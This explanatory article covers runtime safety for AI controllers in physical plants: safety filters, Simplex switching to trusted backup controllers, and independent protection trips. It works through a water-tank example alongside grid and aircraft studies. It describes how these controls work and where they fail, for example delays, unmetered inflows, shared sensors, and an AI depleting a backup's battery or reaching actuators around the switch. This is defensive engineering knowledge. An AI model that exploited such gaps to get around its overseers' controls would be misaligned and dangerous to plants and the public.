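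Under these conditions the waterworks could retrain its AI, or replace it with another company's, without repeating the safety argument. A worse AI would have more of its commands rejected but would not raise the limit on risk. This is a strong reason to build filters this way, but somebody must still calculate the safe commands and certify the fallback, which Wan and colleagues assume can be done. Their theorem also covers only a single filter, not several acting on different parts of one plant.

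### What a filter cannot know

Wan and colleagues' second theorem concerns plants whose instruments do not reveal their full state. Suppose the AI has held the tank at 3.0 m for hours, so an unchanging reading is normal. The water may still be at 3.0 m, where full inflow is safe, or the sensor may have stuck and the water risen to 4.95 m, where full inflow will overflow the tank. The filter receives the same readings in both cases, so it has to treat them alike.

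Let β be the chance that the filter refuses the safe command in the first case, and *a* the chance that it permits something unsafe in the second. Let δ measure how well the available information distinguishes the two, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

*a* + β + δ ≥ 1

The filter permits full inflow in the first case with probability 1 − β. In the second case, permitting the same command is an error, and the probability of doing so can be lower by at most δ. The error probability is therefore at least 1 − β − δ, however sophisticated the software. With identical readings, δ is zero, so a filter that allows full inflow 99 percent of the time when the tank is at 3.0 m also allows it at least 99 percent of the time when the tank is nearly full. A second instrument that raised δ to 0.95 would lower that minimum to 4 percent.

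Engineers can still keep the tank safe in three ways. They can make the dangerous case impossible, for instance with an overflow pipe at 4.0 m that drains water faster than the pump can add it. They can permit only commands that are safe in both cases, which under the 5 percent rule means an inflow of no more than 0.005 m³/s, one fortieth of the pump's capacity. Or they can hand control to the fallback, which could stop the pump.

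### Tests on simulated power grids

Researchers have often tried filters on power grids because voltage and frequency have to stay within narrow bands. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese simulated a standard 39-node, 60 Hz test grid. They put a filter on each of five inverters, the devices that connect sources such as batteries and solar farms to the grid. Each filter adjusted its inverter's power using only local frequency measurements. The two researchers then raised the load by 525 MW in a fraction of a second.

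In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) also tested filters on a 39-node grid, but theirs adjusted the targets of the generators' voltage controllers. One test raised every load by 15 percent over one second, and another raised every load by 20 percent over two seconds.

Both studies filtered conventional controllers. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) put a shield on a learned controller that could disconnect lines in a simulated 14-node grid. The shield simulated each action one step ahead and replaced it with "do nothing" if any line would exceed 98 percent of its rated load. Malik then took a line out of service and counted how many of 200 steps the grid survived.

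| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, sudden 525 MW rise in load | Frequency at several inverters leaves the ±0.07 Hz band | Frequency at all five inverters stays in the band |
| Albustami and colleagues, 15% rise in load | Lowest monitored voltage is about 84% of nominal | About 92%, still below the 95% limit |
| Albustami and colleagues, 20% rise in load | Voltage collapses after 2.61 seconds | No collapse in 3.8 seconds, but voltage leaves the permitted band |
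| Malik, loss of a line | Grid survives 50 steps, with peak line load at 121% | 158 steps, with peak line load at 114% |

The filters helped in every row, but only the first one kept the grid within its limits. Malik's shield rejected an average of 23.6 actions per run and still let lines overload, partly because doing nothing is not necessarily safe after a line has failed. Malik's figures deserve less weight than the others because the paper still contains placeholder instructions for inserting its charts and describes one of the compared controllers inconsistently.

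Filters reduced performance only slightly where researchers measured it. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) tests a method that corrects a learned controller's actions during training whenever they seem likely to break a voltage limit. Violations became much rarer, while power losses during training rose slightly. The paper notes that this shows safer training but does not by itself show that the trained controller is safe without the corrections. On a simulated pole-balancing task, *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score of 136 with a barrier filter, compared with 137 and 141 without it on two versions of the task.

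The best evidence from real equipment comes from September 2024, when Singletary and colleagues tested a filter based on barrier functions on a modified F-16. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter passed all 14 test points, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. The pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a badly behaved AI, but an aircraft in a planned test is much better understood than a national grid after several faults.

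### Where filters break

A filter protects only against the hazards its designers wrote into it. In six simulated control tasks, the Koopman filter allowed no violations of the limits it protected, but the AI still broke speed and angle limits that had no barrier function. The tank's filter similarly prevents overflow but does not stop the AI from running the tank dry.

Some errors in the filter's model or measurements are harmless, while others can make the tank overflow. If the upper part of the tank had an area of only 10 m², the gap could shrink by 10 percent per step instead of 5, but the tank still would not overflow. An unmetered inflow is more serious. If a leaking valve adds 0.02 m³/s with the outlet shut, the water rises 1 mm per second even after the filter has stopped the pump, and a tank at 4.9 m overflows in 100 seconds. A level sensor that reads 10 cm low can also cause an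 overflow, because the filter would still allow 0.01 m³/s with the water at the rim. Under constant full-flow commands, the tank would go from 4.0 m to overflowing in about eight minutes. Designers can correct for a known sensor error by subtracting it from the gap before calculating the limit.

A filter that uses a learned model of the plant adds another danger. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A predictive filter searching for a safe continuation could therefore choose one that the model wrongly predicts is safe.

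Weak actuators caused most of the failures in the grid tests. When no available command satisfied the barrier condition, Albustami and colleagues' filter chose one that kept the shortfall small, which prevented a collapse but could not keep the voltage in its band. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese repeated their test with realistic limits on the inverters' power. Two inverters reached their limits, and the frequency at one of them fell below the band the filter had maintained before. The owner has to hold some power in reserve, because a filter cannot supply more than the equipment has.

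Delay is a problem even when the equipment is strong enough. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's filters kept the frequency in the band when they responded within about 0.012 seconds. Slower filters allowed violations, which appeared sooner in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used for the design. Engineers relying on the simplified model could therefore have chosen a filter that was too slow. Faster measurement does not fully solve the problem. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating a rate of change directly from frequency readings can amplify noise.

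The calculation also takes time. Albustami and colleagues allowed their filter 20 milliseconds per step. In the hardest test it averaged 15 milliseconds but once took 87, and they could not prepare the filter for a 140-node grid in a practical time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends a fallback for when the optimisation fails. At the waterworks, a 30-second-old level reading could be 30 cm too low, so the filter should subtract 30 cm from the gap or reject the reading.

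All these allowances make a filter more conservative. If customers steadily draw 0.12 m³/s, the 5 percent rule cannot hold the tank above 3.8 m, because at that level it limits the inflow to 0.12 m³/s. The perfect filter could hold the same tank at about 4.9 m, so the tank stores roughly 22 m³ less water under the rule. The utility could recover most of that storage by adding the measured outflow to the limit. But with that change, the tank could overflow before the next command if the outlet shut just after a command at 4.95 m.

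Filters that test a backup manoeuvre can be overcautious for another reason. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that such a filter may block a command because the backup would fail afterwards, even though the AI's own plan would have stayed safe. Some of this caution is justified, because nothing guarantees that the AI will follow its plan.

In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the conservatism to settings that engineers tune by hand and then leave fixed. They train the controller and the barrier settings together and build the constraint into the neural network, which removes the need for a separate filter. In their simulations, the constraints held and the method needed less computation. At a waterworks, though, this would put the safeguard back inside the AI's own program, where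 retraining could change it.

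## Switching to a trusted backup controller

A filter has to find a safe version of every command the AI sends. Engineers can avoid that work by leaving the AI's commands unchanged while the plant is well within its limits, and switching control from the AI to a backup controller when the plant nears a limit. The backup is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. According to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), Lui Sha and colleagues proposed it in 1994 for trying out new, complicated controllers on safety-critical equipment, and Danbing Seto and colleagues used it in 1998 to update control software while the equipment kept running. It also suits a neural network, because nobody has to prove anything about the controller that may be disconnected. *Assuring Learning-Enabled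 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses Simplex as the layer that protects a physical system during operation, now in systems that include large language models.

Simplex has three parts. The AI controller normally runs the plant, the backup controller keeps its own command ready, and a decision module reads the state of the plant and connects one of the two controllers to the actuators. Suppose the tank has an inlet valve between it and the pump. When the water level reaches a fixed trigger, the decision module switches to the backup, which closes the valve.

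The AI must have no route to the valve that bypasses the switch. In one experiment, Nesti and colleagues ran both controllers on a single chip, using a hypervisor, which is software that keeps operating systems separate. The neural network ran under Linux, and only the trusted side could access the sensors and the motor. The decision module also switched to the backup if the network's output arrived late.

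### Why the edge of the safe set is too late

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the decision module can't only check whether the next state is safe, because physical systems have inertia. The tank's inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close, since stopping the water abruptly could damage the pipe. If the flow falls steadily from 0.20 m³/s to zero in that time, another 2 m³ enters the tank and raises the level by 0.10 m. A tank at 4.95 m with full inflow and the outlet shut is therefore still in the safe set, but the backup can no longer prevent an overflow.

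Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, therefore distinguishes three sets of states, each inside the one before.

| Set | Meaning | In the tank, at full inflow with the outlet shut |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | The plant breaches no hazardous limit | Below 5.0 m |
| Recoverable set | The backup can still keep the plant in the safe set | Below 4.90 m |
| Trigger set | The decision module leaves the AI in control | Below 4.75 m |

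Al-Eryani, who studies learned controllers for mobile phone networks, says that confusing the recoverable set with the safe set is a common error. If the decision module waits to switch until the plant reaches the edge of the safe set, the backup may be unable to recover it.

The recoverable set depends on the backup as much as on the plant. If the tank had no inlet valve and the backup had to use the slow pump from the last section, which takes 200 seconds to wind down, the recoverable set would end at 4.0 m.

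The recoverable set is easy to find for a tank but hard to find for most other plants. According to Mehmood and colleagues, engineers can calculate a backup and a switching rule directly when both the plant's behaviour and its limits are linear, but have no direct method otherwise. For a pole balanced on a motorised arm, Nesti and colleagues approximated the set with an ellipsoid, then simulated the backup from states along its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent. The backup recovered from all of them, but the researchers note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating provably correct switching logic automatically.

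### The delay budget

The tank's trigger is 15 cm below the edge of the recoverable set to allow for delay and sensor error. The decision module reads the level every 10 seconds. The water may pass the trigger just after a reading, in which case the module misses it for a whole cycle and the level rises another 0.10 m. The sensor may also read up to 0.05 m low. Together with the closing valve, this gives

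trigger level = 5.0 − *q*(*T*<sub>d</sub> + *T*<sub>c</sub>/2)/*A* − *e*

Here *q* is the inflow, *T*<sub>d</sub> the delay before the switch acts, *T*<sub>c</sub> the valve's closing time, *A* the tank's area and *e* the sensor error. The closing time is halved because the inflow falls steadily as the valve closes. For this tank, the trigger is 5.0 − 0.20 × (10 + 10)/20 − 0.05 = 4.75 m.

If a reading can also be lost in transit, the delay becomes 20 seconds and the trigger drops to 4.65 m. Capping the AI's inflow at 0.10 m³/s would raise the trigger to 4.85 m, as long as something outside the AI enforces the cap.

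Designers can also express the budget as time. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) describes a scheduler that tracks how long the current safety guarantee will last and starts the fallback when one sampling interval or less remains. In the tank, the guarantee ends at a reading of 4.85 m, the recoverable limit minus the sensor error. At full inflow, the reading takes 10 seconds to rise from 4.75 m to 4.85 m, so the rule gives the same trigger. The scheduler's guarantee assumes that the fallback starts instantly and that designers have already checked that it works from every state in which the scheduler might start it.

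The trigger marks the latest safe moment to switch, but switching earlier may be better. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) scores possible switching times by how recoverable the plant would be, how much better the backup would do than the current controller, and how abrupt the handover would be. It also rules out waiting for a plant that has left the certified region to drift back in.

Engineers have to measure delays in the real system, because the slow part may not be the obvious one. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), AI agents manage a mobile network. Applying a new setting took a median of 0.26 seconds, but the whole loop took about 7 seconds, mainly because the agents acted only once every 5 seconds. In 10,000 measurements on Nesti and colleagues' balancing arm, the trip from the trusted side to the neural network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, just under the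 4 milliseconds available. A slower trip could still occur, and it would probably cause an unnecessary switch, because the module treats a late answer as a reason to switch.

### Checking the backup's plan at run time

In the original Simplex design, engineers prove that the backup is safe before they install it. This requirement excludes controllers that work well but are hard to prove safe, including neural networks. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex does not require this proof and instead checks each of the backup's plans during operation.

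The AI proposes a command, and the backup controller extends it into a plan that ends in a condition the plant can stay in indefinitely. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first step, which is the AI's command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards the plan and carries out the next step of the last plan that passed.

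Suppose the tank's level reads 4.60 m and the AI proposes full inflow. The plan is to fill for 10 seconds, close the valve over the next 20 and leave it closed. The water would stop at 4.80 m, or 4.85 m if the sensor reads low, so the module accepts the plan. At a reading of 4.80 m, the same plan could end at 5.05 m, so the module rejects it and follows the previous plan, which starts closing the valve immediately. The water then stops no higher than 4.95 m.

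The system is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan and the decision module only replaces that plan with another safe one. Every command the system carries out therefore belongs to a safe plan, however bad the AI and the backup are. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the AI stays in control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the backup and the decision module recognise a safe plan whenever there is one.

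The design was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle, which had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The backup used neural networks that other researchers had built to keep two aircraft apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, but with the decision module all three stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the aircraft made much larger detours under the networks alone. In the hardest test, 15 aircraft crossed and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

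Black-Box Simplex makes safety depend on the model that the decision module uses for its simulations, rather than on the backup. A margin of half a foot is fine in a simulation where that model is exact, but for real aircraft the required distance would have to be larger to cover the model's errors. Computing time also limits how far ahead the module can simulate. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one laptop simulating all 15 in turn could cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions.

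### Handing control back

The AI should not regain control of the tank as soon as the level falls below the 4.75 m trigger. Suppose customers draw 0.12 m³/s and the AI keeps commanding full inflow. The backup would close the valve, the level would fall below the trigger, and the AI would reopen the valve. This cycle would repeat about once a minute until the valve wore out. If the AI has to wait until the level falls to 4.0 m, each cycle takes more than five minutes.

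Nesti and colleagues used such a gap on the balancing arm. Their index of instability was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup took over at 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. Designers can also set a minimum time between changes. *Taming the Agentic RAN* used 8 seconds, slightly longer than the 7-second loop, and its test software would not start if the setting was shorter than the loop.

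A gap or a waiting time doesn't remove the cause of the problem. If the outlet is still shut when the AI regains control of the tank, the AI may well fill it again. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) keeps the backup in control until every condition on a list holds, and the waterworks could put "outlet open" on its list. On a small rover that Nesti and colleagues also tested, a person had to acknowledge an emergency stop before the neural network could drive again.

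Black-Box Simplex returns control to the AI as soon as one of its proposals passes the decision module's check. In a simulation with 12 robots crossing a circle, the module rejected the AI's proposal 10 times, and all the robots still reached their targets without colliding. Quick returns are safe because the module checks a complete plan every time, but frequent switching could still wear out equipment such as a valve.

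Some AI controllers adapt to faults during operation. If the inlet valve sticks half open, the controller might need a minute to learn how the valve now responds. A switch that permanently disconnects the AI at the first bad reading would cut it off before it could recover. A recovery deadline gives it time to adapt. When the water passes 4.0 m, the AI might get 60 seconds to make it fall. Even at full inflow with the outlet shut, the level would then be 4.60 m, still below the trigger. The longest useful deadline is 75 seconds, because at that rate the level trigger would act by then anyway.

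Engineers can set such a deadline from trials using conformal prediction, a statistical method. They record how long the AI took in 99 successful recoveries and use the 95th shortest time as the deadline. If a new fault resembles the ones in the trials, a recovery that is going to succeed has at least a 95 percent chance of finishing by then. This limits how often the switch interrupts a recovery that would have succeeded, but protecting the tank still depends on the trigger at 4.75 m.

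*Reversible Simplex Supervision* instead requires a score that measures the distance to the goal to fall by at least a fixed amount at every step. If it doesn't, the backup controller takes over. For example, if the score starts at 10 and has to fall by 0.5 each time, the learned controller reaches the goal or hands over within 21 steps.

### Letting the AI and its guard share information

Simplex usually overrides the AI without telling it why. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) lets information flow both ways. When the AI's plan breaks a safety constraint, the trusted side sends it the constraint and asks for a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the system uses it. Otherwise, the backup takes over. At the waterworks, the message might be that the inflow can't exceed 0.05 m³/s for now. Retrying is safe as long as the check never passes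 an unsafe plan and the backup still has time to act afterward. A retry that took one 10-second cycle would use up another 10 cm of the tank's margin.

Passing information from the AI to the trusted side is more dangerous, and safety standards prohibit the trusted side from relying on unverified machine learning. Bansal and colleagues let the trusted side use AI output only where that output is independent of the function the trusted side guards. In their example, a self-driving car has a simple laser-based detector that looks for obstacles the AI has missed. The detector uses the lane markings detected by the AI to tell whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane or the next one.

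The researchers tested this in simulation, with ten runs for each design and an obstacle that the AI failed to detect. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected car crashed every time, while the one-way and two-way designs always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the one-way design braked so readily that it finished only one of ten runs, while the two-way design finished seven. In a separate simulator, a planner that received the safety constraints finished 29 of 39 runs.

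The cost appears when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*₁ be the chance that bad lane markings cause a dangerous action directly, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that bad lane markings mislead the trusted detector. The chance of a dangerous action is then *f*₁ with the one-way design and

*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

with the two-way design. If *f*₁ is 0.1 and the others are 0.5, that is 10 percent against 32.5 percent, compared with 55 percent for a car with no protection.

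Bansal and colleagues treat this double failure as outside the guarantee of either design. Neither output feeds into the other, but both came from the same neural network, so one unusual scene could spoil both. The waterworks would run the same risk if its decision module let the tank fill higher whenever the AI predicted strong demand, because whatever made the forecast wrong might also make the AI command too much water.

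### What switching has done in practice

The longest record of switching to a trusted backup controller comes from fighter jets, where the backup takes over from a human pilot rather than an AI. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force uses on F-16s and F-35s, takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has passed out. It pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. It had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023, according to *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023).

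That figure includes only the rescues. Unwanted pull-ups matter too, because pilots who find them annoying may switch the system off. Castrejon describes a June 2019 test in which an F-35C flew low over West Virginia to confirm that there were no false warnings. Auto GCAS's task is easier than that of most backup controllers in a plant, because the ground doesn't move and climbing is nearly always safe.

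The Air Force also uses switching for AI. Two test aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base, a Learjet and the X-62A VISTA, fly experimental control software within deliberately tightened limits on speed and other variables. If the aircraft exceeds those limits, a human pilot takes over.

Aviation also has a standard for the method, ASTM F3269. The standards body ASTM International first published it in 2017 for drones and broadened it to other aircraft in 2021. It covers functions too complex for ordinary certification, such as neural networks. Under it, the developer bounds such a function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and has to show that these simpler parts, and the data they use, are reliable enough for the hazard involved. At the waterworks, that would mean examining the level sensor, the decision module, the backup and the valve much more closely than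 the AI. The standard applies only to aircraft, so a water company could use the method but could not claim its regulator had accepted it.

There is less evidence from infrastructure, and it comes mostly from simulation. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* covers microgrids (small local power grids) controlled by neural networks. It uses barrier functions to prove that the backup controller is safe and to derive the switching rule. In an industry-standard simulator, the design kept the microgrids safe even when an attacker interfered with the neural network. When the network behaved unsafely, the switch came on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. The rule therefore leaves the AI in control for almost as long as is safe, but a delay of a few periods that the designers had overlooked could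 make the switch too late.

An earlier version of the paper (2022) adds a module that retrains the neural network after each switch, treating the command that caused the switch as a mistake to avoid. The safety argument still holds because it depends on the backup and the switching rule, which the retraining does not change.

Nesti and colleagues' physical tests were small but included real motors and delays. When somebody pushed the balancing pole, the backup steadied it and then returned control to the network. In another test, a neural network drove the rover along a 20-metre corridor. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands, the backup slowed the rover near the walls and it still finished the course. The tests did not cover faulty sensors. The researchers also did not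 predict the next state before accepting a command, a step they say a full guarantee needs, but they wrote that omitting it never caused a problem in their experiments.

### When the plant cannot simply stop

The tank's backup can close a valve and wait, but a power grid's backup has no equivalent option, because switching everything off would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. Leaving everything as it is may also be unsafe, as it was in Malik's simulated grid.

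In such plants the backup has to keep controlling the process. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air, could fly in non-intersecting circles until people step in. That is safe only while the fuel lasts. Plants have similar limits, such as the charge in a battery, so engineers need to know how long the backup can keep the plant safe and what happens after that.

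Closing the valve and waiting isn't always safe, even for the tank. If firefighters are drawing 0.18 m³/s when the backup closes the valve at 4.75 m, the tank runs dry in about nine minutes. A better backup would open the valve at 3.0 m and close it at 4.0 m. The recoverable set then has a lower limit as well as an upper one. If demand rises to 0.25 m³/s, no controller can hold the level, because the pump delivers only 0.20 m³/s. A tank at 3.0 m would be empty 20 minutes later. The backup then has to reduce demand by cutting off less important customers. Grid operators do the same in an emergency, disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest.

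One backup may not suit every situation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes keeping several. The decision module estimates the conditions each backup would operate in, rules out the backups that couldn't recover the plant under those conditions, and picks the fastest of the rest. It can switch backups as the plant's state changes. On a grid, one backup might draw on batteries and another might disconnect customers. But each backup, and each switch between backups, needs its own analysis.

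### Enough authority to undo what the AI did

Al-Eryani requires the backup to have more control authority than the AI, because otherwise it can't undo what the AI has done. The tank gets by with less, since its level stops rising once the valve closes. Other plants keep moving away from their target unless something pushes them back. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor ρ at each step and the limit is *x*<sub>max</sub>. To hold the plant at the edge of the safe set, the backup has to be able to push back by at least

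(ρ − 1) *x*<sub>max</sub>

per step. If the deviation grows by 8 percent per step, that is 8 percent of the limit. In the simplest case, with one variable, a backup that can manage only 4 percent can't recover the plant once the deviation passes half the limit, so the AI has to lose control well before then.

Limits meant for the AI can weaken the backup. A cap of 0.10 m³/s in the pump's motor drive is hard for the AI to bypass, but it also applies to the backup, which then can't keep up with the firefighters. The cap should apply only while the AI is connected. The PUR-1 reactor avoided this problem because its AI had its own weak rod, separate from the main control rods.

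The AI can also use up resources the backup needs before the switch happens. Suppose a grid's backup needs 10 MW from a battery for half an hour, or 5 MWh, while operators start another generator. If the AI has spent the afternoon selling the battery's power, voltage and frequency may be normal when the backup takes over, but the battery may hold only 1 MWh, enough for six minutes. The decision module therefore has to monitor the battery's charge along with voltage and frequency, and disconnect the AI before the charge falls below 5 MWh.

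## Separate protection systems that stop the plant

The filter and the backup controller both need a correct level reading, a working computer and a valve or pump that responds. If any of these fails, the AI can overfill the tank despite both guards. Engineers therefore also rely on the protection system, which shares as little equipment as possible with the controls. In the tank example, this system cuts power to the pump.

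### From sensor to final element

Refineries, chemical plants and similar sites call an electronic protection system of this kind a safety instrumented system. A sensor measures the hazard, logic compares the reading with a limit, and a final element, usually a valve or a power switch, acts on the plant. At the waterworks, a float switch opens a circuit when the water reaches 4.90 m. This cuts the current to a relay, and the contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the pump motor, springs open. If the pump takes 10 seconds to stop from full flow, another 1 m³ enters the tank and the level stops at 4.95 m.

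The pump runs only while the circuit carries current, so a broken wire also stops the pump. HSE recommends fail-safe designs like this one. It also prefers a trip signal that acts directly on the final contactor, because programmable motor controls can fail in ways that are hard to predict. The float switch should therefore act directly on the contactor rather than through the motor drive that enforces the AI's inflow cap.

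The backup controller now has to stop the level rising before it sets off the trip. If the backup triggers at 4.75 m, the level reaches the rim in its slowest recovery, so the trip would sometimes stop the pump while the backup was already closing the valve. If the trigger is lowered to 4.65 m, the level stops rising at 4.90 m even in the slowest recovery.

After a trip, the pump should stay off until somebody resets it. Otherwise, customers drawing 0.12 m³/s would lower the level by 10 cm in 17 seconds, the pump would restart, and the AI could fill the tank again. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires a reset unless otherwise specified. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), which adopts the standard's 2003 edition unchanged, also calls for a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that works without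 the safety system's logic.

Nuclear reactors have a similar system, with separate instruments that measure quantities such as neutron flux, coolant pressure and temperature. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnetic drives hold the control rods, and the protection system cuts the current to the drives when a reading crosses its limit. The rods then fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still produces heat from radioactive decay, so the reactor stays safe only if cooling continues.

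Automatic train protection enforces a speed limit that changes as the train moves. Onboard equipment uses the distance to the next stopping point to calculate the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, and applies the emergency brake if the train goes faster. On many driverless metros, a separate system drives the train and the protection system supervises it, much as the float switch supervises the AI.

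None of these systems has to identify the cause of the controller's mistake. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC), suggests pairing AI with the simplest possible technology to keep the AI's unknown failures from causing harm.

### What independence means

A protection system is independent if the fault that makes the controls dangerous cannot also disable the protection. Separate electronics alone do not ensure this, because the two systems can share other things.

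| Shared item | How one fault could defeat both systems | Separation at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A level sensor sticks at 3.0 m, so the AI keeps filling and the trip never acts | The trip has its own float switch |
| Logic | The control computer freezes with the pump running | The trip uses a relay outside that computer |
| Actuator | The inlet valve jams open | The trip cuts the pump's power instead |
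| Power | A failed supply freezes the AI's last command and disables the trip | The trip has its own supply, and losing it stops the pump |
| Network access | An intruder or a faulty AI agent changes the commands and the trip level | Technicians can change the trip only at its cabinet |
| Maintenance | A technician calibrates both instruments against the same faulty gauge | Different people check them with different equipment |

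IEC 61511 sets conditions for sharing a device between control and protection. If the device's failure would require the protection system to act, someone has to show that the overall risk is acceptable.

In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders reached a petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which showed why engineers need to separate the protection system's network too. Information can still flow out of the protection system, so the AI may read whether the trip has acted, as long as it cannot change the trip's settings.

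A separate protection system still needs testing, because otherwise nobody notices when it has failed while idle. Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* explains that the tank that overflowed at Buncefield in 2005 had a gauge for the staff and an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. The gauge stuck, and the switch was inoperable.

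### The chance that the trip fails

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a protection system does not act when the plant needs it. Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, and technicians test the whole trip every *T* hours and repair any fault. A failure is about equally likely at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. For a single channel, with one sensor, one piece of logic and one final element, this gives

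PFD ≈ λ*T*/2

Take a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test. The PFD is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088, which means that the trip fails about once in every 114 demands. (The next section covers duplicate channels and the faults they share.)

IEC 61511 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The risk reduction in the table is how many times rarer the function makes the hazardous event.

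| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The tank's trip, at 0.0088, is just inside the range for SIL 2. That figure is not enough to rate the trip SIL 2, because the calculation covers only random failures, and engineers can assess many design and software faults only by judgement. SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industries. Under the standard, designers who seem to need a SIL 4 function should consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection. At the waterworks, they could add a large overflow pipe.

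A SIL applies to the whole chain, and HSE notes that the actuator is often the least reliable part of it. If the contactor accounts for 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of the tank's failure rate and the logic for 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, replacing the relay with perfect logic would lower the PFD only from 0.0088 to 0.0083.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every dangerous failure. If the technician lifts the float and sees a light come on, but never checks that the pump stops, the test will miss a contactor that has welded shut. Over ten years of such tests, the average PFD would be about 0.056, in the SIL 1 range. HSE therefore wants tests to cover the whole chain.

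### How the AI changes the risk

How often the tank overflows depends on how often the trip has to act as well as on how reliable it is:

overflow frequency = demand rate × PFD

If the AI causes a demand on the trip once in 50 years, the tank should overflow about once in 5,700 years. If the AI causes one every 5 years, the tank should overflow about once in 570 years. The risk is ten times higher in the second case, even though the trip is identical and still qualifies as SIL 2. The risk calculation therefore has to include how often the AI causes demands, even when the AI is kept out of the protection system.

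Estimating the demand rate is the hard part. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed Buncefield, suggests drawing a demand tree. Engineers write the hazardous event at the top of a page and repeatedly ask "how?", covering start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They leave out all protective measures and stop when they can give each cause a frequency.

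The same guidance distinguishes equipment failures from human errors, which matters for AI. Suppose repair crews shut the tank's outlet twice a year for six weeks each time, about 2,000 hours a year. Ordinary control equipment with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest an owner may assume, would fail during those hours about once in 50 years. Counting only those hours is reasonable if failures happen at random and somebody checks the equipment before each closure. It is wrong for mistakes that arise from the task itself, because they happen during the dangerous period and not at random.

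An AI that has never encountered a closed outlet is closer to the second case. The closure triggers its mistake, so the demand rate is the number of closures a year multiplied by the chance of an error at each one. With two closures a year and a one-in-ten chance of error, the AI causes a demand every 5 years on average. HSE wants failure rates to be based on experience in similar applications, reliability analysis or industry data. There is little such experience for AI controllers, and HSE's guidance calls using a learning system for direct process control "novel".

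Even an AI that controls nothing can raise the demand rate. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the hypothetical example of an AI that analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends dropping some tasks. With less maintenance, the turbine could have more unnecessary trips. Those would lead to reactor trips, each of which puts a demand on the reactor's safety systems. The regulators use the example to show that an AI can increase the risk even if its own failure seems to have little effect on safety.

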